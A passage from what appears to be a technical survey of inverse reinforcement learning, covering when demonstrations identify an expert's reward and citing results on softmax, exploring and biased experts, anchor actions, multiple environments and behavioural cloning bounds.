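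Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly a learner can estimate the reward of a softmax expert whose temperature it knows. Their method estimates the expert's action probabilities with behavioural cloning, multiplies their logarithms by the temperature, and then searches all the shaped versions of the result for the one with the smallest average square. This fixes $V$ by convention, and Belomestny and colleagues state clearly that the procedure selects one of the compatible rewards without removing the ambiguity.

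If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the expert's policy, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. If the states are continuous and the learner assumes only that the action values vary smoothly, progress is much slower. The squared error then falls in proportion to

$$N^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

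up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state and $\beta$ measures the smoothness. With ten dimensions and $\beta = 2$, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. A matching lower bound shows that no other method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

Belomestny and colleagues weight the error in each reward by how often the expert takes the action. This is why their bound for smooth action values gets smaller as the temperature falls, which seems to contradict the table above. At a temperature of 0.1, the student rests once in 22,000 times, so an error of 10 in the reward for resting adds less than 0.005 to the average squared error. An estimate can therefore have a very small average error and still be badly wrong about the reward for an action the expert almost never takes. A learner needs that reward to predict behaviour in a new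 environment.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead give a guarantee about behaviour. They calculate how many demonstrations it takes to find a reward whose optimal policy does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward. For rewards built from ten features with values between −1 and 1, their formula gives about 19,200 trajectories for a shortfall of at most 0.1 per step, with 95% confidence. With an entropy bonus, they also bound the average distance between the learned policy and the expert's, where the largest possible distance is 2. The bound is 0.45 at a temperature of 1, but 1.41 at a temperature of 0.1, which guarantees very little. Both guarantees are for the environment in which the expert acted.

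### Experts who are still learning

A softmax expert's mistakes are informative because the expert makes worse mistakes less often. An expert who is still learning can also reveal how bad an action is by how quickly the expert gives up on it. Russell asked in 1998 whether one could infer a reward by watching an agent during learning instead of afterwards. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, answer the question for multi-armed bandits, which are problems with a single state and several actions, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average. The demonstrator sees the rewards and gradually settles on the best arm, while the observer sees only which arms the demonstrator pulls.

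One of their demonstrators uses a rule called successive arm elimination. Each round, it pulls every remaining arm once. After $t$ rounds it allows each arm's average reward a margin of error of $\sqrt{2\log T/t}$, where $T$ is the total number of pulls, and it drops any arm whose average is below the best by twice that margin. An observer who knows the rule can therefore estimate the difference between the two arms' mean rewards as twice the margin at the time of the drop. With 10,000 pulls in total, an arm dropped after 300 rounds is worse than the best by about 0.5, and one dropped after 1,200 rounds is worse by about 0.25.

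The demonstrator in this example never randomises, but its choices vary because it responds to the random rewards it receives. This variation is enough to reveal magnitudes.

Guo and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator pulls an arm $n$ times on average, no observer can guarantee an error much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for that arm. Their estimators achieve this up to a logarithmic factor, both for successive elimination and for upper confidence bound, which always pulls the arm with the highest plausible average. An observer who saw the actual rewards would do only slightly better. The result also implies that an observer learns less about the rewards from a better demonstrator. With two arms, the error is proportional to one over the square root of the demonstrator's regret, the total reward it loses while learning.

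However, exploration alone isn't enough. Suppose a demonstrator pulls arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the one with the highest average. The length of the random phase doesn't depend on the rewards, so, as with the epsilon-greedy student, the observer learns which arm is probably best but not by how much. Guo and colleagues also show that a simple estimate based only on how often the demonstrator pulled each arm, and not on its rule, doesn't converge to the right answer however long the demonstration runs.

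The researchers tested the method in simulations and on battery-charging data, where each arm was a charging protocol and the reward was the battery's lifetime. With 20 protocols, the estimated lifetimes became more accurate as the sequence of experiments grew longer. The demonstrator was an algorithm whose rule the observer knew, and the lifetimes were drawn from distributions fitted to real experiments and physical simulations. With a human demonstrator, the observer would not be given the learning rule. If the observer knows the type of rule but not the size of its margins, it can still recover the differences between arms up to a common scale, much as it can for a softmax expert whose temperature is unknown.

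Bandits also leave out the hardest part of the student's problem, which is telling an action's immediate reward apart from its future value. A bandit has only one state, so an action has no effect on future rewards.

### Experts with systematic biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational expert is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated people with various biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. A short-sighted agent, for example, ignores rewards beyond a certain horizon, and an optimistic one overestimates the probability of good outcomes. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they could not have checked the inferred reward against it.

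The first experiment used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the environment and the exact form of the bias. Every type of bias except one led to better inference than perfect rationality at one or more strengths. The exception, based on prospect theory, distorted the size of gains and losses. With trajectories of 30 steps, a moderately strong optimism bias was the most informative. Many other settings made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that biases help in general.

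The student example shows why a bias might help. Suppose the student is short-sighted and counts later rewards at half their value. Under the true reward, studying then seems worth $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ and resting seems worth 1, so the student rests. If $x$ were 300, the student would study. A rational student studies whenever $x$ is at least 2 more than $y$, whereas the short-sighted student requires a difference of at least 4. Both students are deterministic, and each one's choice reveals at most one bit. But if the learner is trying to decide whether $x$ is 3 or 300, only the short-sighted student's choice helps, because the rational student studies in both cases.

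A driving simulation shows the same effect. The simulated driver had to merge into traffic, with four possible rewards that differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. The table shows how much information the learner gained about the reward (at most 2 bits) and how closely a second method's estimate matched the true reward (1 is a perfect match).

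| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.81 bits | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.01 bits | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four rewards. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake the car in front, while the others would merge normally.

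Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. In some problems with one state and two actions, a learner can infer nothing from a rational expert's policy about which of many rewards is correct, but can identify the reward exactly from a softmax expert's policy. For example, the first action might always be better, but by a different amount under each reward. The rational expert then always takes the first action, while the softmax expert takes it with a different probability for each reward. The result assumes that the learner knows the exact policy, so in practice the learner may need a great deal of data to benefit from it.

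The benefit also depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased agents as softmax experts, its estimates were sometimes worse than its prior beliefs. Similarly, if the learner assumes that the short-sighted student is rational, it will infer from seeing the student rest that $x$ is worth at most 2 more than $y$, which excludes the true difference of 3.

In many cases, a learner that modeled the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed softmax choices. Modeling short-sightedness as heavy discounting helped even when the expert actually had a fixed planning horizon. But the learner needed a precise model of the bias to do better with a biased expert than with a rational one.

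### Demonstrators who all make mistakes

The method of Kim and colleagues requires only limits on the demonstrators' losses, not a model of why they make mistakes, and it keeps every reward that satisfies all the limits. They measure the remaining uncertainty by how far behaviour that is optimal under the true reward could fall short of the optimum under one of the remaining rewards.

They prove two bounds on this shortfall. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second is small if, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules that reward out, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Demonstrators with different weaknesses can therefore be useful together even if each is poor.

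To test this, the researchers built a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers collected 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and repeated the experiment on 20 random maps. They measured how far optimal behaviour fell short under the single reward each method selected.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
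|---|---|---|
| Intersection of feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method hardly improved because it tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and these demonstrators mostly missed shortcuts.

A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required up to five software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made invalid calls to the others. The experiment measured how often the learned model preferred a correct answer to one with a single mistake. With the new method, the rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

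If the shortfall is low, behaviour that is optimal under the true reward is also nearly optimal under the selected one. The selected reward can still be far from the true one, since a constant reward also has a shortfall of zero. Kim and colleagues address this by choosing, from the remaining rewards, one that separates the demonstrators as much as possible from a much worse baseline policy.

If the limits on the demonstrators' losses are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and gradually tightening them by trial and error. A limit that is too tight will rule out the true reward. In the earlier example, the student who always rests actually loses 1, so a limit of 0.5 would lead the learner to conclude wrongly that $x$ is worth at most 2.5 more than $y$.

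## Can several environments, several experts or outside assumptions settle the reward?

Watching the expert in several environments can reveal magnitudes, even if the expert never chooses randomly. Suppose studying always leads to $x$, while resting leads to $x$ with probability $q$ and to $y$ otherwise. A university can set $q$.

As before, the true student studies when $q$ is below one third and rests when it is above. At the switching point the two actions are equally good, which means that

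$$r_1(s_0,\text{rest}) - r_1(s_0,\text{study}) = (1-q)\,\big(V_2(x) - V_2(y)\big).$$

A learner who sees the student switch at $q = 1/3$ can therefore conclude that the immediate gain from resting is two thirds of the difference in value between $x$ and $y$. (The true numbers are 2 and 3.)

The learner can find the switching point by bisection. At $q = 1/2$ the student rests, so the switching point is lower. The student studies at $1/4$ and rests at $3/8$, so the switching point is between those two values. After ten environments the learner has narrowed it to between 341/1024 and 342/1024, which puts the ratio between 0.666 and 0.667. The student obsessed with $x$ would switch only at 149/150, and the student who enjoys studying would never switch.

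Apart from harmless constants, only the scale is still unknown, since 200 and 300 would give the same switching point as 2 and 3. We can predict what the student will do without knowing the scale. If studying leads to $x$ with probability $p$ and resting leads to $x$ with probability $q$, the student studies exactly when $p - q$ is above two thirds.

The method works only if a switching point exists. A student who prefers rest to any chance of $x$ will rest at every $q$, so the learner gets only an inequality.

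### When the learner can choose the environments

Amin and Singh prove a general version of this for rewards that depend only on the state. Their experimenter can set every transition probability and observes the agent's complete deterministic policy in each environment. The algorithm has two stages:

1. To find the best state, pair up the states. In each pair, one action stays put and the other crosses over, so the agent's choice shows which state it prefers. The winners go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament. A second tournament finds the worst state.
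2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for ever and a gamble between the best and worst states, which the agent then never leaves. Bisecting on the odds of the gamble shows where each state's reward lies between the worst and the best.

A single environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. With 100 states, 24 environments are enough to find every state's reward to within 1/1024 of the range: seven for each of the two tournaments and ten for the bisection. If the true reward isn't constant, only its scale and offset remain undetermined.

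Amin and Singh acknowledge that few experimenters have that much power. They also consider an experimenter who must pick from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. At each step, their greedy algorithm picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining rewards. To do almost as well as the best plan with $n$ environments, the algorithm needs about $n$ times a logarithmic factor of them.

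Distances in a maze can also reveal how large the rewards are. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, the agent chooses a second rewarding square over its favourite when the favourite is at least 11 steps away and the other at most 4. They also ran simulations on 10-by-10 grids where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 different mazes one at a time, with several settings of a standard selection rule, but even with the best combination, the estimated reward for some square was off by more than 5 on average.

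### What a fixed dataset contains instead

An offline learner can't choose $q$, so it depends on the environment having changed while the data was being collected. Rolland and colleagues point out that one expert adapting to a changing environment is as useful as several experts in different environments, and that economic environments change all the time.

With a deterministic expert, though, each change adds only an inequality. Suppose the student starts resting when the rule that lets everybody reach $x$ is introduced, and the record covers that change. Resting must then be at least as pleasant as studying. We could not learn this from any number of trajectories recorded before the rule, but it places the ratio only between 0 and 1. A record is much less likely to include ten well-chosen values of $q$ by accident than one such change.

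Even this inequality requires the learner to know where the untried action led, both before and after the rule. The trajectories show only that studying led to $x$ before and that resting led to $x$ afterwards. If the learner knows nothing else, Proposition 8.1 applies to each period separately. The first period requires a certified reward to make studying at least as pleasant as resting, and the second requires it to make resting at least as pleasant as studying. So only rewards that make the two equally pleasant are certified. The second environment makes the certified set smaller because a reward must now explain the behaviour in both periods, wherever the untried actions led.

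The student must also have known about the rule and had the same tastes before and after it. Amin and Singh's experimenter builds each environment and knows what it offers, but someone reading an old record usually has to reconstruct what was on offer.

### Two environments and a softmax expert

A softmax expert provides equations instead of inequalities, so two environments may be enough. At a temperature of 1, the true student studies 73.1% of the time when resting leads to $y$ and 11.9% when it leads to $x$. Taking log-odds, as before, gives

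$$\big[r_1(s_0,\text{study}) - r_1(s_0,\text{rest})\big] + \big[V_2(x) - V_2(y)\big] = 1, \qquad r_1(s_0,\text{study}) - r_1(s_0,\text{rest}) = -2.$$

Resting is therefore 2 more pleasant than studying, and $x$ is worth 3 more than $y$. The same calculation separates the three students from the earlier comparison:

| | Studies when resting leads to $y$ | Studies when resting leads to $x$ | Immediate gain from resting | Value of $x$ minus value of $y$ |
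|---|---|---|---|---|
| True student | 73.1% | 11.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Enjoys studying | 73.1% | 73.1% | −1 | 0 |
| Obsessed with $x$ | practically 100% | 11.9% | 2 | 300 |

(In practice nobody could estimate the 300, because the obsessed student would never rest in the first environment.)

Observing two experts with different discount factors works as well as observing one expert in two environments. Suppose a second student has the same reward function as the first but counts later rewards at half their value. When resting leads to $y$, this student's log-odds are $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, so the student studies 37.8% of the time. The first student's log-odds are 1, which is 1.5 higher, so half the difference between $x$ and $y$ is 1.5. The learner has to know both discount factors to make this inference.

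Cao and colleagues prove the general result for processes that run forever. The earlier formula for a softmax expert's reward, with discounting added, applies to each expert. Because the two experts share a reward, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, that gives 40 linear equations in 20 unknowns, which are the two experts' values in each state. The equations determine the reward up to a constant unless some shaping of the reward, other than adding a constant, would leave both experts' policies unchanged.

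Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $S$ be the number of states. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{A}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{A}} \end{pmatrix} = 2S - 1.$$

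The rank can't reach $2S$, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

Both groups tested their results with exact policies and transition models. Cao and colleagues generated a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. With one expert, whose discount factor was 0.95, their method reproduced the policy almost perfectly from six starting points but didn't find the true reward. When they added an expert with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. Rolland and colleagues found that the rank condition held in all 100 random problems with 18 states. It also held on a 100-square grid whose two environments differed only in how often the agent's moves were random, 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

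With finite data, the accuracy of the reward estimate depends on how much the environments differ. Given 2,000 of the student's trajectories from each environment, the learner can estimate the difference between $x$ and $y$ to within about 0.17 with 95% confidence. If resting in the second environment led to $x$ only a tenth of the time, the margin of error would be about 1.4, while the true difference is 3. The rank condition holds in both cases. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated transition models, which requires the matrix to be far enough from losing rank that estimation error could not account for its full rank.

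The main weakness of this approach is that it assumes the experts share a reward. Data can test this assumption when there are more equations than unknowns, as in the problem with 10 states. If no reward fits both experts, they have different rewards or at least one isn't a softmax expert with the assumed temperature and discount factor. For the student, two environments give two equations for two unknowns, which always have a solution, so testing the assumption requires a third environment. For example, if resting led to $x$ half the time in the third environment, a shared reward would imply that the student studies 37.8% of the time.

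### What no number of experts can reveal

Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments there are. Suppose the student likes sunshine. Nothing the student does affects the weather, so sunny days add the same amount to the total reward under every policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes such an exogenous variable, the reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of experts.

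The student's liking for sunshine would affect choices only in an environment where the student could influence how much sunshine they get, for example by moving abroad. In other environments, the learner may already know enough to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that all rewards compatible with the observed experts correctly predict behaviour in a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would rule out none of those rewards.

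They checked this on a grid with a randomly changing wind. After four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, adding more experts gave no further information about the reward. The reward was still not identified, but a recovered reward led to the right policy under a new distribution of winds. They also used a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, in which productivity varies for reasons outside the firm's control. With 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification, but the recovered reward was good enough for a third environment in which productivity was far more volatile.

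In the investment model, the remaining ambiguity disappears if we assume that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment. Two experts then identify all three weights exactly. An analyst can read sales, capital and investment from a company's accounts, but the result depends on the assumption that the firm cares about nothing else.

### Knowing the reward of one action

Econometricians often have only one environment and rely on an anchor action, whose reward they know in every state. Kang gives the example of John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost.

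Magnac and Thesmar proved that an anchor identifies the whole reward of a softmax expert. Rearranging the formula for a softmax expert's reward, with the anchor action $a_s$ in state $s$, gives

$$V_h(s) = r_h(s,a_s) - \lambda \log \pi_h(a_s \mid s) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

The learner knows everything on the right except $V_{h+1}$. As $V_{H+1} = 0$, it can start at the last stage and work backwards to find every value, and the values determine the rewards of all the other actions. (Kang's version of the proof is for a process that runs for ever. Discounting then ensures that the equation has exactly one solution.)

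In the student example, suppose the learner knows that resting earns 1, $x$ earns 3 and $y$ earns 0, and that $x$ and $y$ each allow only one action. Then $V_1(s_0) = 1 - \log 0.269 = 2.31$, so studying must earn $2.31 - 3 + \log 0.731 = -1$, which is correct. But the learner had to be told three of the four rewards. In general, the anchors supply the one number per state and stage that the expert's choices leave undetermined.

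Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it fits any softmax policy. That is true for the environment in which the expert acted, but not for predictions about a different one. Suppose the learner sets the rewards for resting, $x$ and $y$ all to zero. The same calculation then gives studying a reward of 1, which describes a student who enjoys studying and doesn't care about $x$. These rewards would give wrong predictions in an environment where resting led to $x$. Records from the first environment couldn't reveal the mistake, because for every choice of anchor values, some reward fits the data perfectly.

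An anchor doesn't identify the reward when the expert is deterministic, either. If the student never rests, $\log \pi_1(\text{rest} \mid s_0)$ is minus infinity and the calculation fails. Even given all the anchor values and the fact that resting leads to $y$, the learner could infer only that studying earns at least −2.

Recent work on transfer takes the anchor as given and studies how best to use the data. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider a softmax expert in one environment and a separate dataset of transitions from a second environment, where the goal is to act well. The obvious method estimates the reward first and then uses it in the second environment, which carries over any errors in the estimate. They propose solving the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of one kind of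 error, the failure to solve the first environment's equations exactly.

In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7 when expert data were scarce, but the shortfall of the resulting treatment policy only fell from 0.171 to 0.168. Both methods have the same target, so the joint one can't correct a bad anchor. The experiment used no treatment as the anchor. To do the same with data from real doctors, someone would have to know how good or bad it is in every clinical state to leave a patient untreated.

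### Pooling experts with different rewards

Experts who want different things can still help the learner if their behaviour has enough in common. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool many softmax agents in the same environment and assume that each agent's log-odds are a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. Suppose there is only one pattern, and the first student's log-odds of studying are 1 for mathematics and 2 for history. If a second student's log-odds are 1.5 for mathematics, they must be 3 for history, even if nobody has seen this student make that choice.

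This reduces the coverage each agent needs, but the agents who visit a state must differ enough to reveal every pattern there collectively. To test this, the researchers deleted observations from the agents who were most informative about one pattern. Errors grew mainly in that pattern, and by more than when the researchers deleted the same number of observations without targeting those agents.

They also compared their method with one that fits each of 128 agents separately, using 500 decisions per agent. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true rewards in states that the agent itself never visited.

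| Simulated environment | Pooled | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Navigation through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Tran and colleagues point out that their assumption can be tested on observed choices, whereas an assumption about the rewards would be harder to test. But the test needs recorded choices, and the method relies on the assumption most where there are none. Pooling also doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. The method requires a known average reward in every state, a generalised anchor, and this average must be the same for all agents. All the environments were synthetic. The theory also assumes that no agent's log-odds are extreme, which excludes deterministic experts.

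### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another option is to assume that actions have no direct costs or benefits, so that the reward depends only on the state. All differences between actions must then come from where they lead. For a softmax expert with discount factor $\gamma$,

$$\lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s)\big) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,b)\big)\,V(s').$$

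With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 30 equations for 10 unknown values, so most softmax policies don't fit the assumption and data can often reject it. Cao and colleagues prove that such a reward exists exactly when the equations have a solution. The reward is unique up to a constant if the solutions differ only by constants. Rolland and colleagues noticed that identifying a general reward from two experts with different discount factors places the same requirement on the transition model.

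The student example shows what can go wrong when there are too few equations. The assumption is false here, because the student finds studying unpleasant. With only one decision to explain, a learner that makes the assumption anyway will attribute the whole difference of 1 to the states and conclude that $x$ is worth 1 more than $y$. It would then expect the student to study half the time if resting also led to $x$.

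When transitions are deterministic, the requirement is simple. Suppose a wrong reward differs from the true one by $\delta(s)$, and the corresponding values differ by $\Delta(s)$. Both rewards explain the same policy, so $\delta(s) - \Delta(s) + \gamma\Delta(s') = 0$ for every possible step from $s$ to $s'$. $\Delta$ must therefore be equal at any two states reachable in one step from the same state. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, $\Delta$ is the same everywhere and so is $\delta$, which means the two rewards differ only by a constant.

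The chain breaks if the state includes the day of the week, because every Sunday state follows a Saturday state and no pair connects a Sunday with another day. One can then raise the reward on all Saturdays and lower it on all Sundays without changing any choice. When transitions are random, the agent also needs enough distinct actions. Cao and colleagues prove that it is enough to have as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states.

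The best-known method based on this assumption is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent, and the classifier's score is a reward for the state plus a potential term. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which the learner could have estimated directly from the record. Kang's proof that the reward can be extracted from this score assumes that the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are connected and training is perfect. In the form Kang describes, the method also isn't offline, because it has to run the learning agent in the environment.

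The assumption gives every action in a state the same immediate reward, so with a deterministic expert and only the expert's trajectories, the condition in Proposition 8.1 always holds. But an untried action might lead straight to the best next state, so a reward is certified only if every state that the expert's action can lead to is among the best. For the original student, any such reward is certified if it makes $x$ at least as good as the other states. But if studying led to $y$ even one time in a hundred, a certified reward would have to make $x$ and $y$ equally good.

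### Rewards that stay the same over time

If the last stage is known and the reward is the same at every stage, the learner can use the expert's behaviour near the end to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Suppose the student decides every day whether to study. Nothing comes after the last day, so the log-odds that day depend only on how pleasant the two actions are. If the student studies 73.1% of the time early in the course and 11.9% of the time on the last day, the learner can work out the difference in immediate reward from the last day and then the difference in future reward from the earlier days, much as if it had observed the student in two environments.

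*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) proves results of this kind for softmax experts with deterministic transitions and rewards that may depend on the action. Such an expert chooses each possible trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the trajectory frequencies reveal the differences between total rewards. Finding the reward for each state and action requires trajectories that combine them in enough different ways, just as finding individual prices from the totals on shopping receipts requires receipts with different combinations of items.

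Cao and colleagues extend this to random transitions and give conditions on the number of stages. For example, suppose $A$ leads to $B$ or $C$, $B$ leads back to $A$, and $C$ leads to $B$. An agent starting in $A$ can return in two or three steps. These numbers have no common factor, and seven stages are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. If every route back took an even number of steps, no number of stages would be enough.

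Random transitions can also hide the reward completely. In a counterexample from Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a much higher reward than the others. The agent can't reach that state more often, so it behaves as if all states were equally good.

This requires assuming that the expert's tastes don't change and that the expert knows when the process ends. Data can test this assumption, because a single reward has to explain the choices at every stage. The learner also has to know the value of whatever follows the last stage, such as the value of a student's grades after the course is over.

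### Continuous actions with a known form of cost

The last assumption can produce equations even when the expert is deterministic. In a simple case of linear-quadratic control, a driver at distance $s$ from the centre of the lane makes a correction $a$, which changes the distance to $s + a$. The driver minimises the sum of $c s^2 + a^2$ over time, where $c$ is the importance of staying in the centre relative to the effort of steering. If a slightly larger or smaller correction would have been better, the driver would have made it, so the marginal benefit of steering must equal the marginal effort. With discrete actions there is no such equality.

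The lowest achievable total cost has the form $P s^2$. Minimising $a^2 + P(s+a)^2$ gives the correction $a = -ks$ with $k = P/(1+P)$. Substituting this back gives $c = P^2/(1+P) = k^2/(1-k)$. A driver who always halves the distance has $k = 1/2$, so $c$ must be 1/2, and one observed correction is enough to calculate it.

The result here depends mostly on the assumed form of the cost. Potential shaping with $s^2/2$ turns the driver's cost into $\tfrac12 s^2 + \tfrac12 a^2 - sa$, and a driver with this cost would make the same corrections. This cost is excluded only because the assumed form has no $sa$ term. Cao and colleagues studied a version with random noise, an entropy-seeking agent and any quadratic reward. Even with a single state variable, two coefficients remained free in addition to the constant. Observing a second agent with a different discount factor determined both coefficients.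 The problem gets worse with more state variables. With four state variables and one control, the policy provides four numbers, while a general quadratic cost on the state has ten coefficients.

Data can test part of the assumption, because the quadratic form is wrong if the corrections aren't proportional to the distance. Cao and colleagues also derive a condition that must hold if a quadratic reward ignores the action. In the driver's case, it requires returning to the centre in a single step. So if the quadratic form is right, a driver who only halves the distance must care about effort. But any $k$ between 0 and 1 fits some $c$, so the observed corrections can't rule out a product term in the cost.

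The demonstrations also don't show what steering does. The driver always chooses $a = -s/2$, so every recorded step halves the car's distance from the centre. A car that drifts back towards the centre by itself, and whose steering wheel has no effect, could produce the same data. Calculating $c$ requires already knowing how the car would have responded to corrections the driver never made.

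## What are such demonstrations still good for?

Such demonstrations are still good for imitation. After watching the student once, a learner can study too, and it doesn't need to know where resting leads because it never rests. In the same environment, it will collect the same total reward as the student, whatever that reward is.

### Why a deterministic expert is easy to copy

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, where the state is the input and the expert's action is the label. The learner picks the policy from a candidate set $\Pi$ that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

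Suppose the total reward of a trajectory is always between 0 and $R$, and the expert's policy is one of the candidates. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that with $n$ trajectories from a deterministic expert, the clone's shortfall satisfies

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Doubling the data halves the bound. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the bound compares the clone with the expert, and a clone copies mistakes too.

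If all the candidates are deterministic, a short argument gives a similar bound. We call a candidate bad if it disagrees with the expert somewhere in more than a fraction $\rho$ of the expert's trajectories. A bad candidate agrees with all $n$ recorded trajectories with probability at most $(1-\rho)^n \leq e^{-n\rho}$. The probability that at least one bad candidate does so is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-n\rho}$, which equals $\delta$ when $\rho = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The clone agrees with all $n$ trajectories, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it isn't bad. It collects the same reward as the expert on trajectories where it agrees with the expert throughout, and loses at most $R$ on the others.

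The argument needs one more step for candidate policies that randomise. The chance that the clone and the expert would choose the same actions throughout a trajectory is the same whichever of them is acting. Disagreement on the expert's trajectories therefore limits disagreement on the clone's own trajectories, which the learner doesn't have.

Older analyses counted individual wrong actions and multiplied by the horizon, because one mistake can take the clone into unfamiliar states where it makes more mistakes. Counting whole trajectories avoids the extra factor, since a trajectory can't lose more than $R$ however many mistakes it contains.

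The problem with 10 states and 4 actions has $2^{20}$ stationary deterministic policies. The short argument shows that about 1,700 trajectories are enough to keep a clone's shortfall to at most 1% of $R$ with 95% confidence, whereas the general bound requires about 14,000. The 20 bits that specify the expert's policy are therefore enough for cloning, though far too few to determine the reward.

If the policy can be different at every stage, the clone has $H$ times as many bits to learn, and the bound grows accordingly. Asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches can then help, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. But if one policy covers all the stages, Foster and colleagues prove that such questions can't improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. When they cloned a simulated walking robot and a player of an Atari game over various horizons, the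 shortfall as a share of the possible reward did not grow with the horizon.

Copying an expert who randomises generally takes more data. With such an expert, the main term of the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and is proportional to the spread in value among the expert's choices. The variance of these values is zero for a deterministic expert and about 0.2 for the true student at a temperature of 1. So the occasional mistakes that reveal the size of a softmax expert's rewards also increase the data needed to copy the expert.

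### When the learner can't represent the policy

The guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates, which may be false if a small neural network has to copy a larger one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning the expert's action values instead, and acting on those, can fail offline even with unlimited data, although action values can be simpler than the policy.

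For example, in a variant of the student's problem, studying leads to $x$, where every action earns 1. Resting leads to $y$, where one of two exercises earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the student knows which. Studying and resting are therefore equally good, but the student always studies.

The learner has two candidate value functions, one for each possible answer in $y$, and the record is consistent with both. If the learner acts on values alone, it has no reason to prefer studying, so it rests half the time. In at least one of the two environments, it then picks the wrong exercise at least half the time. Its expected loss there is at least 1/4, the same figure as in the theorem. A clone would study every time, so its expected loss would be zero.

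Viano and colleagues also prove that any offline method, including one that doesn't act on values alone, can need a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states. This can happen even when the problem has only two stages and the correct value function is known to be one of two candidates.

The difficulty disappears if the expert visits enough of the states. If some students had started in $y$, the record would show the right exercise there. Viano and colleagues prove that an existing offline algorithm called SPOIL succeeds when the expert is optimal, the correct value function is among the candidates and the expert's trajectories cover the states well enough. Identifying the reward would require much more, because the expert would also have to try other actions. But a deterministic expert reaches many states only by chance, and the researchers don't consider good coverage easy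 to achieve in practice.

The alternative is to ask the expert for advice in the states the learner itself reaches. In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 neurons per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Cloning worked well when the learner was as large as the expert but got worse as the learner got smaller. A method that combined the expert's advice with value functions did well even at the smallest size.

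Knowing the reward does not replace what demonstrations provide. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner that knows the exact reward and can query the expert may still need a number of rounds proportional to the number of states. The learner knows which states are worth reaching but still has to find out which actions lead to them.

### Choosing one reward from many

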